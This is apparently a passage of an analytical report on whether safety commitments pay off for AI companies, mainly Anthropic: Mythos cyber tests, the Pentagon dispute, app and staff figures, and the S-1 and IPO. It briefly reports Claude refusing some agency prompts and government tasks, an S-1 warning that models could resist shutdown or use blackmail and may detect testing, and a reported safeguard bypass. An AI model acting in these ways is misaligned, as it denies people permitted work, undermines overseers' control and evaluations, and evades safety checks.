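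AISLE, a security company, reported that cheap open models could identify the same flaws. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, relays a similar report from Hugging Face's chief executive. But as *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out, AISLE had told the models which parts of the code to examine and what sort of flaw to look for. Finding a flaw in a whole operating system without such hints is much harder.

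The best independent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Its average progress was less dramatic, at 22 steps compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The test can therefore support either a view of steady improvement or a claim of a breakthrough, though an attacker would presumably care more about completed attacks.

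The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which the institute tested in May, completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The April version had failed to take over a second simulated network, but the newer one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's warning thus described a real capability, though these tests can't show whether the danger justified withholding the model.

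Anthropic soon loosened the restriction. On 2 June, the day after submitting its draft S-1, it invited about 150 more organisations into the programme. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which the company had "yet to develop". A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, quotes Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, saying that the company felt more confident in its safeguards. Filters block risky requests about biology and cybersecurity and usually pass them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, which cost half as much as Fable 5.

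Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to offer such models widely once it had suitable safeguards, so the release wasn't a change of plan. The timing is harder to defend, because either the engineers finished the safeguards within a week or the company settled for less than the standard it had just described. Daniela Amodei gave a competitive reason on 4 June, saying that if Anthropic never released such a model to the public, another company would. She also said that defenders needed a head start. The first partners had nine weeks before the public release, while the organisations invited on 2 June had at most one week.

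The warning's effect on sales is hard to judge because Anthropic was also selling a better model. The warning may also have harmed the company. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass what were presumably the models' safeguards. The warning may not have caused the order, but a company that describes a model as a threat to national security gives officials a reason to intervene.

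According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), by September Anthropic was again selling an updated Fable to the public but still limiting the updated Mythos to vetted partners. OpenAI had published all of GPT-2 within nine months, whereas Anthropic sold a filtered version of its model to the public after nine weeks but kept control of the less restricted one, so its commitment gave way only in part.

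### What OpenAI talks about

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied the language OpenAI uses about itself in 424 articles from its website and 30 research publications from December 2015 to July 2025. They counted how often 75 concepts appeared each year, used software to group phrases with similar meanings, and read the items that mentioned ethics to see how OpenAI used the word.

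Only 16 of the 424 OpenAI web articles that researchers examined contained "ethics" or a related word, and the article with the most mentions was describing a new executive's previous job title at Uber. Mentions of safety rose from 64 in 2022 to 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024, when ethics was mentioned seven times. OpenAI discussed ethics more often with academic readers, using some form of the word in 31 of the 180 publications the researchers screened, or 17 percent. The researchers conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety, giving less attention to questions about justice and the communities AI affects, which they call ethics-washing.

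The evidence about vocabulary is good, but it doesn't establish ethics-washing, because the researchers didn't compare OpenAI's words with its conduct. They leave that to future work. Their yearly figures are also raw counts, which would rise if OpenAI published more. And a count can mix different meanings of a word. "Policy" peaked on the website in 2017 because, in a training method called reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a program uses to choose its actions. The study covers only OpenAI, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind talks differently.

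It does show that OpenAI chose different words for different audiences, as the marketing view would predict. The increase in safety talk after 2022 is more ambiguous, because OpenAI had just acquired a mass market and many new risks to write about.

### Critics who share the fear

Some of Anthropic's harshest critics share its view that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In 2025 one of them argued that the company was untrustworthy and that its staff should press for stronger governance or consider stopping work on more capable models. Anthropic's leaders had reportedly given two early investors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. But in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed its peers on most common tests.

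Some employees have replied that holding back was a strategy at the time and never a commitment. Outsiders can't tell who is right because Anthropic never published such a promise, which is a good reason to give little weight to private assurances, even sincere ones.

A complaint about severance agreements is better documented. Anthropic had asked some departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and not to reveal that they had made the promise. Such agreements matter because employees are often the only people who can tell outsiders that a company has broken a commitment. After the agreements became public in July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that using them routinely conflicted with the company's mission. He said Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. He also said that some agreements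 had been unclear about whether people could mention them, but former employee Neel Nanda said that his had explicitly forbidden it.

The same critic objects to Anthropic's lobbying and doubts that the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the board could restrain its executives. Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the critic's whole case, but individuals have defended the company against similar attacks. An employee who joined in 2021 said that another critique got many facts wrong, and that a severe or wilful breach of the scaling policy would be a reason to quit. The employee keeps the full list of such reasons private, so outsiders can't take much reassurance from it. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, accepts that it is fair to ask why someone worried about AI would invest in Anthropic, but thinks the company would have raised the money without him. If so, sympathetic investors never had much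 leverage over it.

### What the three views predict

The three views make different predictions less often than the arguments between their supporters suggest, so the evidence often can't distinguish between them. Each can explain why customers like a reliable model and why companies keep promises that are easy to keep. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, competition was intense and policymakers in Washington had lost interest in strict rules. That fits both the view that the pledge was marketing and the view that it was meant to influence regulation.

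| | Standards rise | Regulation is shaped | Marketing gives way | Where the evidence cannot separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | They pay for care and leave companies that fall behind | No clear prediction, because lawmakers are the main audience | They pay for capability and reliability, but not for safeguards that inconvenience them | **All three** allow for strong sales of a reliable model |
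| Investors | They accept delays and mark a company down for weakening safeguards | They gain when a law burdens rivals or a costly law fails | They reward fast releases and resist long delays | **All three** allow investors to back a fast-growing company with a good safety reputation |
| Lobbying | Companies help turn their own practices into law, then accept stricter rules | Companies back rules that hurt rivals more, or light rules that head off heavier ones | Companies praise regulation in general and resist rules that would cost them business | **All three** predict support for a light law such as SB 53 |
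| Costly promises | Companies keep them, and rivals copy them | Companies keep them while they help to influence lawmakers | Companies drop them when competition makes them expensive | **The last two** coincide when political pressure falls as competition grows |

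## Whether customers, staff and the public reward safety

Strong sales of a reliable model are consistent with all three views, so Anthropic's growth doesn't show which is right. A more useful question is which kind of safety customers, staff and the public each reward, and what else they might have been rewarding at the time.

### What business buyers pay for

Business buyers benefit directly from some kinds of safety. A bank that lets a model answer its customers suffers if the model invents a fee or leaks an account number, and it must satisfy its own regulator that it controls such risks. Safeguards against biological weapons mostly protect other people, so the bank has little reason to pay for them.

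The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, which buyers notice every day. It also runs safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and it requires customers to accept a policy that prohibits certain uses. Only the training is clearly a selling point, because the other two layers restrict the buyer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, encountered such restrictions in 2025, when the commercial model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners until the model suited the agency's work.

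Investors in the AI companies produce some of the best-known surveys of buyers. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical decision-makers in mid-2025. It estimated Anthropic's share of business use of language models at 32 percent and OpenAI's at 25 percent. Only 11 percent of respondents had changed supplier in the past year, and Menlo said those who did wanted better performance more than lower prices. It credited much of Anthropic's gain to how well Claude writes code. People who build software with a model probably care more about performance than compliance officers do, so the sample may understate the demand for caution.

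Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers the same year. It reported that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability. But security in a purchasing survey usually means protecting the buyer's own data, so a company could rank first on security while doing nothing about catastrophic misuse.

Anthropic's success with businesses also reflects what it chose to build. Observer reports that Daniela Amodei called business customers "the best spiritual fit" for the company's values, and that more than 70 percent of ChatGPT use is for personal tasks. A company that concentrates on coding and office work will win more business customers than an equally careful one that builds a general companion.

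None of these figures measures what a buyer would give up for a supplier's safeguards against catastrophe. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 came closer to testing this, because Anthropic publicly refused a large customer and a rival took the work within hours.

### The Pentagon dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see or block what the military did with the model. In July 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

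That autumn the department asked Anthropic to let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

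Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave some up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have covered Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power and sell cloud services to the Pentagon. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later the official who had written its justification emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

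OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the value of the deal at up to $200 million. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". Customers who compared the companies were therefore choosing between two that claimed to have safeguards.

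The government had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. The court found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government punished the company a day after Amodei's public statement, although the same two restrictions had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude and gave the company a top-secret clearance.

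The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military decisions during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

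Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of defence work, but the September ruling does not bar other agencies from using it.

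The two courts disagreed about why the government punished Anthropic. If Lin is right, the government objected mainly to the publicity and might have tolerated the same restrictions from a quieter supplier. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning is more worrying for companies that build safeguards into their models, because it implies that a safeguard can count against a supplier even if the supplier never mentions it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

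In October, seventeen former national security officials, including the former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, told the court that no company could keep a commitment to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

### Downloads, uninstalls and subscriptions

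Consumers responded immediately, making Claude the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States on 28 February. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that some social media users were urging others to abandon ChatGPT, but that the long-term effect on Anthropic's business is unclear.

The most detailed figures come from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports each figure as a change from the day before.

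| US apps, change from the previous day | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday 27 February | +37% | +14% |
| Downloads, Saturday 28 February | +51% | −13% |
| Daily users, Saturday 28 February | +5% | −13% |
| Daily users, Sunday 1 March | +8% | −5% |

Claude's daily downloads doubled in two days, and on 2 March they passed ChatGPT's for the first time. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose 28 percent on the Friday and another 25 percent on the Saturday, a total increase of 60 percent. Subscriptions are better evidence of a reward than downloads because people pay for them.

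ChatGPT lost much less than the headlines suggested. Its US uninstalls on the Saturday were almost four times Friday's, and one-star reviews rose 775 percent. But downloads had risen on the Friday, so by Sunday they were only about 6 percent below Thursday's level. The fall in daily users may partly reflect people working less at the weekend. ChatGPT's worldwide daily users rose 3 percent on the Monday.

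A small movement of users can explain both results, because ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. If 1 percent of ChatGPT's users had also taken up Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60 percent. A commitment can thus greatly benefit a small company while barely hurting its bigger rival, which then has little reason to copy it.

Other things could have caused some of Claude's rise. The app had been 124th in Apple's US ranking on 28 January and climbed about 100 places before the final week of the dispute. Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl in February and had recently made it easier to import a user's history from another chatbot. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, also rose faster than usual, so the news may have drawn people to chatbots in general. None of this explains why ChatGPT's uninstalls jumped on the day after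 its Pentagon deal. The dispute almost certainly caused much of that weekend's movement, but the figures end on 3 March, so they don't show how many people stayed with Claude.

They also can't show what people were rewarding. The refusal concerned surveillance and weapons, and many people have strong opinions on those subjects without worrying about runaway AI. It also set Anthropic against an unpopular president, who called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, praised the company for defending its own business choices against the government. People who liked Anthropic for any of these reasons might not have cared about a delayed model or a stricter biology filter.

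### What the refusal cost

The lost contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. At $200 million over two years, it was worth at most $100 million a year. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* gives Anthropic's annualised revenue as $10 billion in 2025 and $47 billion by mid-2026, so the contract was about 1 percent of the earlier figure and 0.2 percent of the later one.

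The designation threatened much more. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, told the court that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from defence work alone might be at risk. The loss across the whole business could reach "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about continuing to work with it. ArcaMax reports that a financial company paused talks over a $50 million contract. A partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the US Food and Drug Administration.

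Anthropic supplied these figures while trying to convince a judge that the government was harming it, so they probably lean towards the worst case. But the government did not dispute that contractors had begun considering how to stop relying on Claude. As far as the record shows, the contractors were afraid of losing government business and had no objection to Anthropic's safeguards. A buyer in that position may leave a supplier even if it admires the supplier's principles.

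The feared losses don't show up in Anthropic's overall growth. Lin's injunction removed much of the immediate threat within a month, and by the end of September Anthropic had nearly eight times as many customers spending at least $100,000 a year as at the end of 2025. It might have grown faster without the dispute, and the risk returned with the September ruling. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports advice from the law firm Blank Rome that contractors should assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

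Anthropic could risk refusing partly because its models were so capable. Hegseth told the company in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". In April, while the government was still defending the designation in court, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. A company with an ordinary product would have had less leverage, so Anthropic's survival doesn't show that a weaker rival could safely take the same position.

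### Staff

Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough, though some said that personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month. A reputation for safety may help a company recruit a few scarce researchers who, like Leike, care about it, even if most engineers care more about pay.

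Broader figures also favour Anthropic, though they are harder to interpret. SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80 percent of its recruits for at least two years. Google DeepMind kept 78 percent, OpenAI 67 percent and Meta 64 percent. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as from Anthropic to OpenAI.

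Anthropic retained staff much better than OpenAI, but Google DeepMind did almost as well as Anthropic without making safety so central to its image. Interesting research, good managers and a rising share price can also keep people in a job. Anthropic's employees had an especially strong financial reason to stay, because investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026 and the stock market valued it at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. The retention figures would be more informative if they separated safety researchers from other staff and recorded why people left.

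Staff can also judge a company by standards its customers never apply. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times presents Amodei's essay, which called for an industry-wide slowdown and independent evaluators inside the companies, as a response to Coxon. If so, one researcher's resignation led to a public commitment within days, and few customers could have had that effect by cancelling a subscription.

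Coxon's resignation doesn't show how many of his colleagues agreed with him. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, so even 50 public resignations would be less than 1 percent of them. Those who stay and say nothing may be satisfied, may think they can do more good from inside, or may not want to give up their shares.

Anthropic's growth may have changed what its staff reward. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists, part of a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good it can and considers AI one of humanity's most neglected risks. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had struggled at times to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A recruit who joined in 2021 was probably taking a risk for the mission. By 2026 Anthropic was also one of the most lucrative places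 in the industry to work, so accepting a job there was weaker evidence that a person cared about safety.

Support for Anthropic's refusal extended beyond its own staff. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies filed a brief in the California case, arguing that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about the risks of advanced AI. Signing a brief is a much smaller sacrifice than changing jobs, but it shows that some people in the industry were willing to support the company publicly against the government.

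### The break with the safety movement

For most of Anthropic's existence, AI safety researchers and policy specialists were among its closest allies. In the months before the share sale, some prominent ones publicly turned against the company. Steven Adler, co-founder of Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Coxon spoke at the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November.

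These critics know far more about AI safety than the average app user, so their loss of confidence deserves some weight. But many of them object to what Anthropic builds as well as how carefully it does so. Someone who wants companies to stop developing more powerful models will judge the leading developer harshly even if it takes more precautions than its rivals. Their criticism is good evidence that Anthropic's commitments no longer satisfy much of its original audience, but weaker evidence that OpenAI, Meta or xAI is safer.

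The break with parts of the movement could still harm Anthropic commercially if it loses recruits who would have accepted lower pay for the mission. It could also make the company's claims less believable, since outsiders who can't assess them often rely on independent specialists. Anthropic may gain little politically from the distance. Hegseth attacked it in February for its "defective altruism", so its association with the movement was already drawing political attacks a few months before parts of the movement disowned it.

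### Public trust

In August 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,400 American adults and found that 59 percent had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The question did not name any company, so the survey did not measure whether people trusted Anthropic more than OpenAI. Low trust could make a credible commitment more valuable, because companies have more trust to gain, or it could lead people to dismiss every commitment as advertising.

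The app figures do compare named companies, but they measure behaviour under intense publicity. Someone who deleted ChatGPT may have trusted OpenAI less on safety, or may have disliked its new customer. Downloading Claude doesn't necessarily mean trusting Anthropic either, since many people keep several chatbots on their phones. The people who acted that weekend were also not a representative sample of the public. Tens of millions of people in the country use ChatGPT, so 5,000 one-star reviews in a day could come from a very small and angry minority.

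Neither Pew's question nor the app figures isolate the effect of a voluntary commitment on trust. An experiment could, by showing randomly assigned groups the same description of a company with or without a pledge and asking how much they trust the company. It would also need to tell some groups that the company had kept the pledge at a cost, or had quietly dropped it. The Pentagon dispute combined a promise, a costly refusal and a presidential attack within four days, so reactions to it can't show how much trust Anthropic would have gained from the promise alone.

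## Whether investors reward safety

Shareholders value an AI company's whole business, while customers and staff respond to parts of what it does. Before buying shares, Anthropic's shareholders could read in its S-1 how the company thought safety might help or hurt its profits.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic lists among its core advantages a culture in which "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. But its explanation of how businesses come to adopt Claude focuses on usefulness. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the S-1, which describes individual users as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because they try Claude on their own, find it valuable and press their employers to buy it. A less careful company with an equally good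 model could sell it the same way.

The company also warns that its mission and governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and reduce the share price. As examples of restraint, it mentions limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview and not building image and video generators, so that its computing power could go to research and safety. The second example may not have been a sacrifice, because a company that sells mainly to businesses and is short of computing power might skip video even if it had no safety concerns.

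Slowing down would be much more expensive. The blogger thezvi cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic's payments to SpaceX alone should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the computers are available, which it expects in December 2026. That is about two and a half times its $1.25 billion monthly rent for the Memphis data centres, so a pause would become more expensive. Thezvi thinks Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. An investor could therefore learn from the filing that Anthropic might slow down for safety, but also that it can hardly afford to.

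Investors would have more trouble finding out what Anthropic spends on safety. The draft S-1 calls the work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear but gives no figure, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic has separately said that about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety during a sample week in July. A single week's figure cannot show whether that share is rising or falling.

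Anthropic's S-1 treats regulation partly as a threat. It warns that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt the company's business, even if its own models were not at fault. Amodei, meanwhile, has asked Washington for mandatory testing before release. The two positions are compatible, because a company can want a particular rule and fear a hastier one, but Anthropic presents regulation to lawmakers mostly as a remedy and to investors as an expense. The S-1's warning also gives shareholders a selfish reason to support common rules, since a rival's carelessness could cost Anthropic money.

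### Why a prospectus differs from a blog post

A company that exaggerates its caution in a blog post mainly risks embarrassment, but if its registration statement contains an important falsehood or a misleading omission, investors who bought the shares can sue without proving intent to deceive. Their case is much weaker if the company warned them about the danger that later cost them money. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, says that Anthropic's disclosures, once the regulator has signed off on them, limit its liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes (Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*). Its liability for harm done by its products is separate.

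Lawyers therefore have good reason to include every danger they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly publish long lists of risks. Anthropic's list fills 93 of 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News, while SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 pages of a prospectus of more than 250 to risks. Older technology companies also warn investors about AI. Microsoft and Alphabet said in their annual reports for 2018 that flawed AI could damage their reputations.

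A warning about human extinction is far more unusual, but it wasn't a surprise, so readers learned little from it. Six weeks before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a mock version of the warning, in which the company could not guarantee that its products wouldn't "precipitate the collapse of civilization".

The law makes some statements more informative. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet because it had told them that privacy failures could happen when Google had already discovered one. A company that has had an accident therefore has a reason to disclose it rather than describe it as a possibility. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents in its S-1. It also told investors that its models may recognise when it is testing them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". That admission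 is more informative than the sentence about extinction because it weakens Anthropic's claim elsewhere that its tests provide strong evidence of what a model can do.

The law constrains statements of purpose much less, because courts usually assume that investors don't rely on vague corporate optimism. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of the capitalised phrase "Company Purpose". Anthropic also says it can't assure investors that it will achieve this purpose, so a shareholder could not successfully sue it for failing to benefit humanity.

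### Whether the S-1 plays down danger and cost

According to thezvi, Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering.

Anthropic could have told investors less about the dangers of AI if it had wanted to seem like an ordinary company. It tells them that models could resist shutdown or use blackmail to keep themselves running, and that it may develop models faster than it can evaluate them. It also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

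But Anthropic's language becomes more distant as the harm gets worse. It writes that "our models" may cause harm, but that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" may pose existential risks, and only if someone develops or uses them irresponsibly. The sentence about existential risk gives no date, whereas Amodei had warned in September that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. Lawyers may be responsible for some of this difference, since a dated forecast could invite a lawsuit if it proved wrong.

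The evidence about cost supports thezvi more strongly. If capability and safety always reinforced each other, Anthropic would never have to choose between them, which would reassure shareholders. He also points out that Anthropic commits to admitting embedded evaluators but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The company says that its mission may hurt profits, but it gives investors no way to estimate how much profit it would give up, or for which safeguards.

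### What shareholders gave up

Anthropic divides money and control among five classes of shares, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One vote a share, together 49.9 percent on general matters | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1 percent on general matters | No |
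| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | Normally none | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

Anthropic's founders vote their single Class F share by majority, so any four of them can control it (Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*). The share keeps 50.1 percent of the voting power however many new shares Anthropic issues. The arrangement begins to end only when two or fewer of the founders or their successors remain. Anthropic told investors that the structure had no direct precedent among public companies (UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*).

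The Trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders and ordinary shareholders elect the other three, who include Dario and Daniela Amodei. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that Trust-appointed directors became a majority in April 2026. In principle, that majority could replace the chief executive, so the Trust could be a real check on the founders.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a weaker check on safety than its position suggests. Its trustees include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and national security expert Richard Fontaine. They are well qualified to oversee a large company, but thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a body for general good governance, not AI safety. The founders and employees, acting together, can also overrule it. Before the public filing, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate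 the arrangement. Public shareholders now have less power over the Trust, but it still depends on people inside the company it oversees.

Public benefit status doesn't bind a company closely, because its directors decide how much weight safety gets. They could justify delaying a model because it was dangerous, or releasing it because a delay would help a less responsible rival.

These arrangements mostly free Anthropic's founders from shareholders. That helps safety if the founders are more cautious than the market, but shareholders are sometimes more cautious than founders. For years, Meta resisted activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. Mark Zuckerberg controlled the votes, so they could not force the company to act. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. If Anthropic's founders became less careful, its shareholders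 would be in the same position as Meta's.

Investors evidently accepted these terms, but it is hard to tell whether they demanded a discount. Before the S-1 was published, PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0, with a possible range of 5.5 to 8.5, the widest on its scorecard. The open questions were how much control the founders would have and whether the Trust would survive. OpenAI may face more pressure over its structure. One critic told Fortune that if the structure prevented a listing at a reasonable valuation, OpenAI might ask state attorneys general to change their October 2025 agreement. Such a request would show what investors think of such constraints more clearly than anything in Anthropic's sale.

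### The November share sale

Anthropic sold shares at $83 in its IPO, and they opened at $111.50 on 19 November. They closed that day at $97.17 (Mint's *Anthropic shares tumble 10% after blockbuster IPO, erase debut gains*). By 24 November they were trading below the offer price (The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*). The IPO raised $93.5 billion after the banks used their option to buy extra shares. A private sale alongside it raised another $26 billion, for a total of $119.5 billion. Some of that went to the co-founders, who were also selling shares.

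Newspapers reported very different valuations, partly because they counted different shares. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) gives two valuations at a price of $88.25, about $1.2 trillion for the shares already outstanding and about $1.6 trillion fully diluted, which includes shares that staff and others have a right to receive later. Those figures imply roughly 13.6 billion and 18 billion shares, which give the following values at other prices.

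| 2026 | Share price | Value of 13.6 billion shares | Value of 18 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | $83.00 | $1.13 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| Peak, 19 November | $111.53 | $1.52 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.32 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| Low, 24 November | $79.42 | $1.08 trillion | $1.43 trillion |

(Mint also says that the company's value fell to $965 billion on the first day. That fits neither share count, and is the same as Anthropic's private valuation in June.)

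Too many other factors affected the share price for the sale to show what investors thought of a company that warns about its own product. Anthropic's revenue had grown from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The sale was also investors' first chance to buy shares in a company devoted to frontier AI on a stock exchange, and they ordered seven times as many as were available. Some may have bought because they expected index-tracking funds, which have to hold large listed companies, to buy soon afterwards.

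The market then turned against AI stocks in general. Investors worried that spending on data centres wasn't paying off quickly enough, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, had just removed its chief executive. Robert Pavlik of Dakota Wealth said in *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (The Korea Times, 2026) that he didn't think investors saw anything inherently wrong with Anthropic. Sentiment about AI doesn't fully explain Anthropic's fall, because the company missed out when the market rallied on Nvidia's reinstatement of its chief executive on 23 November. Other explanations offered included an excessive share price, insider selling and competition from cheaper open-weight models, but investors could have worried about any of these without thinking about safety.

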